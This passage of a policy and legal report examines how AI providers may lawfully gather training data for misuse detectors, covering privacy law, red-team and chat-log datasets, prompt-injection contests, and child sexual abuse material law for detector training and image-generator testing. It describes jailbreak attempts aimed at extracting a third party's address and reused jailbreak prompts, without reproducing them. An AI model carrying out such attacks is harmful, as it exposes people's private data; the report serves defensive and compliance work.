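These arrangements help customers keep control of their data, but they can leave detectors with too few examples from business use. A detector trained mainly on consumer chats might do badly on businesses' longer prompts, as OpenAI's early models trained on public datasets did. A provider could get more of these examples by asking a few business customers to contribute conversations under a separate agreement.

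### California's rule on reasonable expectations

The United States has no general federal purpose limitation rule, but California has a fairly close equivalent. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a business may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to its original purpose, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. The state's regulations require the original purpose to match consumers' reasonable expectations. In one of their examples, people who use a flashlight app wouldn't expect it to collect their location.

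Under the regulations, a consumer's expectations depend on their relationship with the business, the information involved, how the business obtained it, how clear the business's disclosures were, and how obvious it was that other companies would be involved. If a use fails the test, the business needs the consumer's consent. Anthropic's open statement about flagged conversations would help it pass, while OpenAI would find it harder to rely on terms that don't mention detector training.

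California also makes exceptions for security. A business may refuse to delete information it reasonably needs for "security and integrity", which the CCPA defines to include resisting malicious, fraudulent or illegal actions and ensuring people's physical safety. This definition covers a stalking detector much more naturally than the GDPR's recital on network security does. A similar exception limits consumers' right to restrict the use of sensitive information. These exceptions apply only to particular rights, so a business that relies on them must still respect consumers' reasonable expectations.

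California's rules for business customers' data are looser than the EU's. Its regulations let a service provider, roughly what the EU calls a processor, use a customer's data to protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity even if the contract doesn't mention this. A provider could argue that training a fraud detector is allowed on this basis. That argument wouldn't work for lawful content that only breaks the provider's own rules, and it's unclear from the wording whether protecting against fraud includes training a detector for other customers.

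### The Federal Trade Commission and privacy promises

The CCPA gives consumers no general right to stop a company from training on data it collected directly from them. For many Americans, the opt-out therefore depends mainly on the company's promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break such promises, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices.

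In *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), the FTC warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for companies to use a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms to give themselves freer use of people's data, for instance to train AI. The agency cited its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, then rented the data to marketers and changed its privacy policy afterwards. The settlement required the company to get customers' consent before applying such changes to data it already held.

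Anthropic emailed users about its move to an opt-out. According to Anthropic, the five-year retention period that comes with the training setting applies only to conversations that users start or resume after turning the setting on. The wider exception for flagged conversations is harder to assess because it could affect text collected under earlier terms. If Anthropic flagged a conversation in March 2025, it could keep the text until March 2027. It collected that conversation under terms that mentioned detection and enforcement, but may still hold it under terms that add AI safety research. Using it for the added purpose without asking the user would resemble the retroactive change the FTC warned about, and in the EU the company would have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used old conversations in this way. It could avoid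 the problem by recording which terms applied when it collected each conversation.

In October, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the FTC had confirmed the subpoenas and was investigating possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. These requests are not findings of wrongdoing, and neither report links them to training on flagged conversations. But if the FTC compares the companies' privacy promises with their practices, it could ask OpenAI whether its opt-out covers misuse detectors, which users cannot tell from the published terms.

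## Red-team records and collections of real attacks

Besides using its own users' flagged conversations, a provider can get examples of misuse by paying testers to attack a model, downloading public logs of real conversations, or copying attacks that people have posted online. Testers know what they are taking part in. Users in a public log agreed to publication, but not to having their conversations train a particular company's detector. People who post an attack on a forum have usually agreed to neither. Prompts from any of these sources can also name a third party, such as a former partner, whose agreement nobody sought.

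### Hired testers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make its chatbots say harmful things. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described the project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 attacks from it. Anthropic told the workers in their instructions that the data would serve research to make other AI models less harmful, and that it might publish the transcripts without attribution. Ganguli and colleagues listed classifiers for harmful content among the intended uses, so a company that trains a misuse detector on this dataset is using it for a purpose close to the one Anthropic gave the workers.

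The dataset's documentation records that the workers consented. In the EU, a provider might do better to rely on legitimate interest instead, because testers can withdraw consent at any time and may not feel free to refuse a company that pays them. Anthropic's workers could raise concerns by email or Slack, but no company can recall a public dataset from everyone who has downloaded it.

The records also contain data about the testers. Anthropic published each attack with a number standing for the worker who wrote it. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each on average. According to the documentation, nobody can identify individuals from the dataset, but hundreds of texts by one person, on topics they chose, could easily contain clues. Anthropic also surveyed workers about their ethnicity, sexual orientation and disabilities, and 115 replied. Because it collected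 the data anonymously, it couldn't study whether a worker's background affected the attacks. An EU company that linked survey answers to attacks would need an exception to Article 9, most likely explicit consent.

Anthropic protected other people less than it protected its workers. It warned workers not to include personal details about themselves, but the warning didn't cover anyone else. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information from the model. They removed transcripts containing text formatted like an address, phone number, social security number or similar identifier, even though the model had invented some of these. This kind of filter would miss a sentence that gives a former partner's name and illness. A provider could avoid most of the problem by telling testers to use invented people.

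Recent public competitions have produced larger collections. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest whose organisers selected 4,700 of the submitted attacks on AI agents for a private benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a later contest produced 271,588 chats from 464 participants, including 8,648 successful attacks. Organisers who build their own test environments can fill them with fictional names and emails.

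Testers are imperfect substitutes for people who mean harm. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template to earn more per hour. The team also couldn't tell whether the crowdworkers who asked about bombs or drugs knew enough to judge the answers, and nobody in the dataset tried to get harmful computer code. These gaps are a reason to study what real users do.

### Real users' attempts in public logs

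The two best-known public logs date from 2023 and 2024. In both cases, researchers offered free access to chatbots and published the conversations.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of one million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. Users didn't register, but they had to accept terms of use that allowed the team to release their conversations. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones for safety research. OpenAI's moderation detector flagged about 5% of the conversations.

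Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published *WildChat*, a collection of 1,039,785 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from about 205,000 IP addresses. They asked users for consent twice. On the first screen, they listed research, service improvement and product development as uses, and told users that the team might publish the data or share them with third parties. In a second window, they asked users to confirm that they agreed to publication and sharing. Of the user messages, 10.5% were classed as toxic by at least one of two detectors.

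These logs contain plenty of misuse, but most of what was flagged is sexual. About 89% of the WildChat user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged 33,968 conversations as sexual and only 863 for self-harm. The detector had no categories for fraud or weapons. A developer who wants to detect stalkers or bomb-makers would have to search the logs again and might find very few.

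Zheng and colleagues trained a detector on their log. They took the 1,000 messages that OpenAI's detector had flagged most strongly in each of five categories, added 1,000 ordinary messages, and had GPT-4 write an explanation for each. They then trained Vicuna, a small language model, on this data and 3,000 conversations from another dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. The test used 110 toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's detector had missed, but only 25 harmless ones. It therefore shows that a public log can help a detector catch more misuse, but provides little evidence about false alarms.

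WildTeaming, a 2024 research project, used such logs less directly. Its researchers had a language model identify the tactics that users tried against chatbots, combined those tactics with new harmful requests, and used the results to train safer models. Generated attacks may not work as well as real ones, but this method has a privacy advantage because a tactic usually reveals nothing about the person who used it. Zhao and colleagues found that many attacks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. One appeared 3,903 times and came from 211 users. A developer can keep that prompt without keeping anything about those users, although extracting it still requires processing their conversations.

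### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

WildChat has since grown, and its latest version runs to July 2025. The edition that includes toxic content, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, contains 4,743,336 conversations. Anyone who wants that edition must explain in detail why they need toxic data, and the maintainers reject vague reasons such as "for research purposes".

*sharetrawl* is a dataset of conversations collected from the public links that chatbot users create to share them. By 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms, including toxic output, and its maintainers update it weekly. They point out that other public datasets lag behind live traffic by six to 12 months, which matters to a developer who needs current attacks. But someone who creates a link agrees to show a conversation to whoever has the link, which is much less than WildChat's users agreed to.

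### What users disclosed

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues examined how much personal information remained in WildChat after its creators had tried to remove it. They ran a commercial detector of personal information on 5,000 English conversations, one per hashed IP address (an address replaced with a code), and it found some in more than 70% of queries. Unexpectedly, 48% of translation requests contained personal information, probably because people paste in real letters and emails.

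The 70% figure overstates the problem in one way, because the detector counted organisations' names and couldn't tell fictional characters from real people. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped the passport-number category as unreliable, although one of its hits was a real passport number. None of the strings flagged as bank account numbers actually was one, but most were access tokens for online services, which can be just as damaging to expose.

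The figure understates the problem in one respect, since a conversation can be sensitive without containing a name or number. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-4 label the same conversations by topic. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive matter such as sexual preferences or drug use, about 4% concerned healthcare, and 0.7% concerned politics or religion. The team checked 20 examples of each topic by hand and found the labels 87% accurate on average, but it didn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 had missed. A conversation about health also doesn't prove that the user was ill. WildChat's users may not be typical, since some may have chosen an anonymous service for things they wouldn't type into their own account.

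The finding most relevant to misuse detectors is that attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards often contained people's names, and in many cases the user was trying to get a phone number or home address. The former partner's conversation is therefore a realistic example of what an attack log contains.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to search participants' own ChatGPT histories and found personal information in 428,865 messages, or 34.5% of the total. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the 70% because the two studies used different detectors and counted different things. In the 2026 study, personal information kept appearing throughout people's histories, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by deleting each user's first few conversations.

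Hashing the IP addresses doesn't make the logs anonymous. Zhao and colleagues considered it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual, but acknowledged that researchers could link conversations from the same user. Researchers have since linked them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the hashes to study how people's use of chatbots changes over time, while warning that one address may not correspond to one person. *PromptPrint* (2026) used 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users to test whether prompting style could help to recognise someone. Its ethics statement treats hashing as removing all personally identifiable information, but the experiment depended on the hashes to group each person's prompts.

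### When a company trains on a research log

If the user had typed the request for the former partner's address into WildChat's chatbot, and a company downloaded the log to train a detector that it sells, the company would become a controller. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) reports that, under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a developer that obtains a ready-made scraped dataset is similarly responsible for its own processing.

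The company can't rely on the consent that users gave to WildChat's researchers, because people need to know who is relying on their consent. It would probably have to use legitimate interest instead. What users agreed to would still affect what they can reasonably expect and whether the researchers' disclosure of the data fits the purpose for which they collected it.

If users had agreed only to publication for research, training a commercial detector would be a new purpose. The presumption in favour of research generally doesn't cover training a detector for deployment, so it wouldn't help the company. The company could argue that safety research and misuse detection are closely linked, and that its use adds little risk because the text is already public. That argument is reasonable for a user who knew about the publication, but weak for conversations about health and weaker still for the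 former partner, who did not put her details into the log.

WildChat's actual terms are broader than this because they mention product development. But they don't specify whose products or what kind, so they are as vague as a privacy policy that mentions only "improving our services". The problem with LMSYS-Chat-1M is that its users consented by accepting the terms of use, whereas the GDPR requires a request for consent to be distinguishable from other matters.

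The following assessments are estimates, and they assume the company has removed names and other details it doesn't need.

| Dataset | What people agreed to or did | Case for training a commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 attacks | Paid work for research on less harmful AI, with possible publication | Strongest, because classifiers were an intended use |
| WildChat | Research, service improvement, product development and publication | Arguable, because the terms are broad but vague |
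| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Terms of use that allowed release | Weaker, because consent came with the general terms |
| *sharetrawl* | Created a public link to a conversation | Weakest, because users did not agree to join a dataset |

A permissive licence doesn't change these results. The 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat has an open licence that allows commercial use with attribution, but the publisher can license only its own rights in the database and can't waive the data-protection rights of the people in it. Academic users sometimes give another justification. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of stories people write with chatbots, cites both users' explicit consent and the public's urgent need to know how people use these tools. A company with a private detector would find it harder to argue public need unless it published what it learned.

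### Attacks collected from forums

People also trade attacks on forums and social media. The EDPB's draft guidelines, adopted in July 2026, list both among the sources that developers scrape. The guidelines concern generative AI, so on a plain reading they don't cover a detector that outputs only a score. They would cover a detector like the one Zheng and colleagues built, a language model that writes explanations. The GDPR applies to both kinds of detector, and the draft is a useful guide to what regulators expect.

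The EDPB wants developers to decide precisely what data they need before they collect any. For a forum where people exchange attacks, this could mean copying the prompt and the date but leaving out usernames, profiles and replies. Developers can train a detector on an attack without identifying who posted it, and keeping the username would be riskier because it would tie a person to suspected misuse. The draft also recommends timestamping data and checking their accuracy, which is sensible in any case because a posted attack may never have worked or may have stopped working.

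Developers should also avoid whole sites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data. A support forum for people with depression would probably be one, though a developer might look there for examples of suicidal language. Even if the people posting had deliberately made their illness public, the developer would need a good reason under the draft to scrape the forum instead of asking for volunteers.

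Another recommendation may affect misuse detectors more than other AI. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a four-page summary, published by the EDPB in October, that recommends avoiding sites that block scraping through robots.txt files (machine-readable instructions to crawlers), similar ai.txt files or CAPTCHAs. People who trade attacks have a reason to block AI companies, so the newest attacks may be on sites that developers are advised to avoid. Because the recommendation is not a ban, a safety team could argue that it should carry less weight when the purpose is to prevent serious harm. Having an employee read a forum and write new examples of the tactics would be less intrusive than copying the whole forum.

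IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* notes that the EDPB recognises that some sensitive data will get through even careful filters, and expects controls at every stage, from the choice of sources to deletion. The EDPB thinks the CJEU's reasoning in *GC and Others*, a case about search engines, may help a developer that collects sensitive data only incidentally and has taken steps to prevent their collection and spread. Developers are expected to assess this case by case. The reasoning would not help a developer that seeks out sensitive posts. The EDPB's consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

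### Sharing attack records

Attack records are often useful to more than one organisation, because an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the 2026 contest on AI agents, which tested models from nine developers. If such records contain personal data, each organisation that receives them has its own duties.

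Those duties depend on who makes the decisions. By analogy with the scraping arrangements that Sidley describes, an evaluator that tests a model on the provider's documented instructions is a processor. If the evaluator and the provider decide together what to collect, they are joint controllers and must agree who answers requests from the people concerned. An evaluator that receives finished records and uses them for its own study is a separate controller and needs its own lawful basis. An evaluator that works only on the provider's systems may not need a copy of the records.

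A government body can't rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks, so those tasks normally have to be laid down in law. A company that sends records to a government also has to justify the disclosure, and under the CJEU's Meta judgment, a general interest in fighting crime is a poor justification. Sending records from the EU or UK to the United States requires a further legal safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses.

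Sharing terms can protect the people whose records are in public datasets. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M forbids users to identify anyone, infer sensitive personal data or pass the dataset on, and it lets LMSYS, the group behind the dataset, require them to delete their copies. The access terms for *sharetrawl* also forbid redistribution, and they require users to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed. This deletion rule resembles Article 19 of the GDPR, which requires a controller that erases data to tell everyone who received them, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

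Such terms are hard to enforce. Another user has re-uploaded the LMSYS dataset, with its licence, despite the ban on transfers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) searched the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face for red-team data and found many duplicates of popular originals. If the former partner's conversation were in a dataset that had been copied this way, the original publisher could delete it and still not know how many copies remained. Keeping a collection private, as the organisers of the 2025 contest intend to do with their benchmark, reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

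Removing details that identify people makes the records safer to share. A recipient testing a detector on a single attack needs the prompt, the response, the label, the model version and perhaps the date. It rarely needs the tester's number or the user's hashed address, and if a record names someone's former partner, an invented name can replace the real one. Records of misuse spread over several conversations are harder to share this way, because the recipient has to know which conversations came from the same account. The provider could give each account a random code that differs for every recipient, so that two recipients couldn't use the codes to combine their records.

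## Child sexual abuse material in training and testing

Removing names makes most attack records safer to keep and share, but it doesn't help with images of child sexual abuse, because holding the images is a crime. Even if a provider passes the compatibility test, has a lawful basis and meets an Article 9 exception, its engineers could still break the law by copying one image into a training set, because complying with data-protection law is no defence to a criminal charge.

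Criminal law on child sexual abuse material mostly concerns pictures and video. EU and US definitions cover visual depictions, so a provider can usually keep a written request for such an image and train a text detector on it, subject to ordinary data-protection rules. Some national laws also cover text. In the UK, possessing written advice on abusing children is a crime, and a chatbot's reply could count as such advice. The legal problem is greatest for detectors that must recognise abuse in images that users upload or a model generates.

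### The EU's temporary law on voluntary detection

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish people who possess abuse images "without right". It lets each state allow a defence for scientific or similar purposes, so whether a developer has such a defence depends on national law.

The EU has separate rules on searching for the material. Regulation 2021/1232 is a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. According to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026), it covers messaging, webmail and internet telephony. These services may search users' messages for abuse material and for adults soliciting children. Under Article 3, a service that finds suspected abuse may store the content and related data for only five purposes:

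- reporting the suspected abuse to the police, the courts or a child-protection organisation
- blocking the user's account or ending the service
- creating a hash, or digital fingerprint, of material reliably identified as abuse
- letting the user seek redress or challenge the decision in court
- answering lawful requests from the police and the courts

The article's list of permitted purposes does not include improving a detector, and the word "solely" rules out purposes that are not listed. A service could argue that training is part of using detection technology, which the regulation permits. That argument might cover processing an image during a scan, but not keeping it afterwards to train the next version of the detector. Services must also delete the data within 12 months.

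The regulation also requires services to use technology that limits errors as far as possible and to publish their error rates. These requirements are hard to reconcile with this list. Services can count the mistakes that human reviewers find, but they can't keep the confirmed images to check whether a new detector would still recognise them.

The regulation probably doesn't cover chatbot providers, because their users write to a machine, not to each other. A provider therefore doesn't need the exception to scan uploads, but it still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR and a defence under national criminal law. The list is still a useful guide to what EU legislators thought acceptable, which included making hashes but not training classifiers.

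### The lapse and renewal in 2026

The regulation lapsed in April 2026, and the EU revived it in July. The Commission had proposed extending it to April 2028, while Parliament's March position was to extend it only to August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament also wanted services to look for previously unidentified material only after a concrete report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority. Such a limit would greatly reduce the use of trained image classifiers, whose main advantage over hashes is that they can find new material.

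Negotiations with the Council failed. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that members rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, and that the law would expire after 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. They no longer had the exception that had protected them from claims that scanning breached the confidentiality of messages.

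In late July, the Council adopted a renewed version of the ePrivacy derogation. Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse* reports that it is valid until 8 April 2028, and CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reports that encrypted messaging services are exempt. Neither report mentions a new purpose for storing suspected material.

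The permanent law has been under negotiation since 2022. Article 22 of the Commission's original proposal addressed training. A company under an official order to detect abuse could preserve information to make its detection technology more effective and accurate, but could not store personal data for that purpose. Because a picture of an identifiable child is personal data, the company could keep error counts and threshold settings, but hardly ever the images. The proposal would also have created an EU Centre to maintain databases of indicators and offer companies free detection technology, so each company would have less need to build its own.

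Even that limited permission may not survive, because it depended on detection orders, which the Council dropped from its negotiating position in November 2025 in favour of voluntary detection. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* describes the renewed law as a stopgap while the negotiations continue.

### Authorised testing in the UK

UK law distinguishes between possessing an abuse image and making one. Someone charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the High Court accepted that academic research could be a legitimate reason, but expected courts to be sceptical. Downloading or copying an image counts as making it, and a narrower defence applies. The defendant must prove that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company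 training a detector could try to use this defence, but it would find out whether the defence worked only after being charged.

Companies that test image generators face the same uncertainty. As a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether AI could produce abuse images. They therefore couldn't tell when safeguards had failed.

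Parliament responded with sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which came into force on 29 June 2026. These allow the government to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making and possessing abuse images and possessing written advice on abusing children. The list also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. The government doesn't appear to have made any such regulations by early December 2026, so developers can't yet rely on the new defence.

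The government can attach conditions to an authorisation and make it a crime to breach them. It can also charge fees and vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Hanson told the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve the regulations and that safeguards would be mandatory (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Ministers plan to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK hotline for reporting abuse images (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). An expert group will work on preventing leaks and supporting the researchers who do the testing (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material*, 2025).

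The power covers testing whether technology can create prohibited material, or has been made or adapted to do so. It doesn't mention training a misuse detector. An authorised tester might be able to run a detector on the images a test produces, since the definition includes activities "in connection with" testing. Keeping those images afterwards as training data is harder to fit within that definition. The government could address this in the regulations only as far as the Act's definition allows.

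*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse images in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. In May, Ofcom advised the government on minimum accuracy standards for detection tools that Ofcom could order platforms to use. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom preferred accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, partly for legal reasons. An audit can examine how a company built and tested its detector, but it provides weaker evidence of accuracy than running the detector on images its developer has never used.

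### Possession, reporting and preservation in the United States

US federal law punishes knowing possession of abuse images with up to ten years in prison, or 20 if an image shows a child under 12. The law has no exception for research or safety testing. Someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a defence, but a developer who needs a dataset cannot rely on it.

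Pfefferkorn explains in *riana.pfefferkorn's Techdirt Profile* that online services must report apparent abuse material once they know about it, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearinghouse. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the time a service must preserve reported content from 90 days to a year. Some providers whose contracts otherwise promise to keep nothing make an exception for suspected abuse images.

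The 2024 Act also allows services to preserve reported content for longer to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. This purpose is broader than those on the EU's closed list, and a provider could argue that it covers improving a detector. But the Act permits preservation and doesn't mention training. Services must also minimise the number of employees with access to the material. A company that copied preserved images into an ordinary training pipeline would be relying on an untested reading of the law, and could face criminal penalties if a court disagreed.

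### The legal risk to red-teamers

Red-teamers who get round an image generator's safeguards risk prosecution, because they may have produced an illegal image. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued that current laws don't protect well-intentioned testers enough or distinguish them properly from malicious users. In a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing.

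Testers can partly avoid the risk by checking separately whether a model will produce adult pornography and whether it will produce ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them, but these checks don't show whether a particular safeguard would stop it. A tester can also send a written request and block the image before the model creates it, which tests the filter on requests but not the filter on images. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recommends tests that are both realistic and legal, though these aims can conflict for image generators.

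Stanford researchers have recommended a federal safe harbour that would let companies test their models without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on the idea. The Justice Department set a partial precedent in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy binds only federal prosecutors and can be withdrawn, so a statute would protect testers better.

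Congress does not appear to have passed such a statute by early December 2026. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, addressed the related problem of screening training data for abuse images. It proposed voluntary federal standards for screening and limits on liability for developers who followed them. Screening is easier to protect than red-teaming because it is meant to remove illegal images, while red-teaming may create new ones.

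Under a safe harbour, offenders might claim to be testers, and a company could leak a collection it had built up in testing. The UK's approach of authorising named testers in advance guards against false claims better than a general defence would, but it may exclude small developers and independent researchers.

### Matching known images by hash

Developers can detect known images without holding any. A hotline or police body calculates a hash of each confirmed image and shares the list of hashes. The provider then hashes every upload and checks it against the list. Ordinary file hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so services use perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The IWF offers small businesses a matching tool called Image Intercept.

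Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, told Congress in 2019 that its expected false-alarm rate was about one in 50 billion. This is the rate of wrongly matching two different pictures, so it doesn't count mistakes in the list of known images or show how many reports are useful to the police. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Irish police confirmed abuse material in 852 of the 4,192 referrals they received from NCMEC in 2020, or about 20%, and judged 471 not to contain any. Those referrals didn't all come from hash matching, so the figures don't contradict Farid's estimate, but they are a better guide to what happens to people after an alert.

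Hash matching can't find new images. The UK's police database holds millions of files, but a border scan that uses it will miss a new image that nobody has added, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Developers also can't use a list of hashes to train a classifier for new material, because the hashes don't preserve what the images show.

### Training where the images are

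For new material, a developer can send its training code to a hotline or police force that is legally allowed to hold the images. That organization runs the code on its own computers and returns the trained model or its test results. Thorn, a US charity that makes detection software, has trained its image classifier partly on data from NCMEC's reporting line.

Laranjeira and colleagues described a strict version of this approach in *Seeing without Looking* (2022). They studied a collection of 2,138 images, some of which showed abuse, held by Brazil's Federal Police. A police officer on the team ran the analysis, and the others worked only from aggregate results, such as the estimated ages of the people shown and the objects in the background.

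This protects the victims and the researchers, but it slows development. The developer of a text detector can often see why it made a mistake by reading the example, but a developer who can't look at the images has to ask the police to describe the errors. Hotlines and police forces also have limited staff and computing power, so they can't retrain a classifier for every company each week. A secure enclave could restrict access technically, but the organisation running it would still need legal authority to hold the images.

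According to the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its permanent proposal, 99.9% of the images that Thorn's classifier flagged at one setting were abuse material, and it found 80% of the abuse material in the test set. The first percentage depends heavily on how common abuse images are. If half the test images showed abuse, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. On a service where one image in 100,000 shows abuse, the same error rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each abuse image it found.

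The assessment also gives a figure of 88% for a Microsoft tool that looks for grooming in conversations, which means reviewers would dismiss about 12 of every 100 conversations it flags. Such figures come from the companies that make the tools. Independent researchers can't easily check them because they would need access to illegal images or private messages.

### Combining nudity and age detectors

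A developer can also train one detector to recognise nudity and another to estimate age, then flag images that score highly on both. The nudity detector can be trained on lawful adult pictures and the age detector on ordinary photographs, so neither needs abuse images. The Australian project My Pictures Matter, run by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, asks adults to donate pictures of themselves as children. The researchers therefore have consent from the people shown, which they could hardly get by copying family photographs from social media.

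A developer who combines a pornography detector with an age estimator still needs abuse images to measure how well the combination works, and someone with legal authority has to run that test. Macedo, Costa and dos Santos tested such a combination on a Brazilian police collection in 2018, and it classified about 80% of the images correctly.

Both detectors' errors affect the combined result. Suppose that one detector recognises 95% of nude images, the other recognises 90% of children and misclassifies 2% of adults as children, and their errors are independent. Together they would find about 86% of nude images of children and wrongly flag about 19,000 of every million lawful images of nude adults.

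Even if both detectors were perfect, they would misclassify some images, because abuse images don't always show nudity and innocent pictures of children sometimes do. In 2021, Google closed the account of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him. Neither score contains the context needed to avoid such mistakes, so a person should review the image before the provider reports anyone.

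### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Developers can also acquire abuse images unintentionally. LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, consists of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions, so developers who download the pictures may download illegal ones. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected abuse images in the dataset, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* discusses his report alongside Pfefferkorn's legal work.

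Thiel used safety scores already in the dataset to pick out links to pictures that were probably explicit, then used PhotoDNA to check the pictures against known abuse images, so he didn't have to view them himself. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a hotline, helped confirm the results. The count is probably too low, because hash matching finds only known images and many of the links had stopped working.

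LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it the same month. In August 2024, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of hotlines. Neither step affected the copies people had already downloaded or the models already trained on the original. Around the same time, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, from Hugging Face.

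Companies have since found much more of this material. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received over a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found suspected material in data it collected for training. Amazon didn't say where on the web the images came from, so the reports were of little use for finding victims or offenders. Developers that screen training data to protect their models can also help the police by recording where each image came from.

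### Abuse images in the NudeNet dataset

The NudeNet case is closer to misuse detection, because developers used the dataset to train nudity detectors. The dataset contains more than 700,000 images collected from the web, and researchers could download it from the file-sharing site Academic Torrents from 2019. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found about 680 images in the dataset that were known or suspected to show child sexual abuse. More than 120 of them showed victims who had already been identified or were known to the authorities.

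That is about one image in 1,000, compared with roughly one in 1.8 million among LAION-5B's links. The two searches weren't equally thorough, but a dataset of nude pictures gathered from the web is a far riskier source than a general one. Developers who combine nudity and age detectors to avoid handling abuse images could still have been handling them in their nudity datasets.

The Canadian centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. Downloading the dataset may have put abuse images on a researcher's computer, which using the finished classifier doesn't do. Academic Torrents removed the dataset after the centre sent it a notice.

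According to 404 Media, the developer Mark Russo had downloaded NudeNet to test an app that finds nude pictures on a user's phone. When he uploaded the dataset to Google Drive, Google's systems detected abuse images and the company suspended his account. US law criminalises knowing possession, so a developer who didn't know what a dataset contained has a defence, but Google's automated detection still put Russo under suspicion. Since the Canadian centre's announcement, developers who still have a copy can hardly claim not to know what it contains.

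## Training detectors on generated examples

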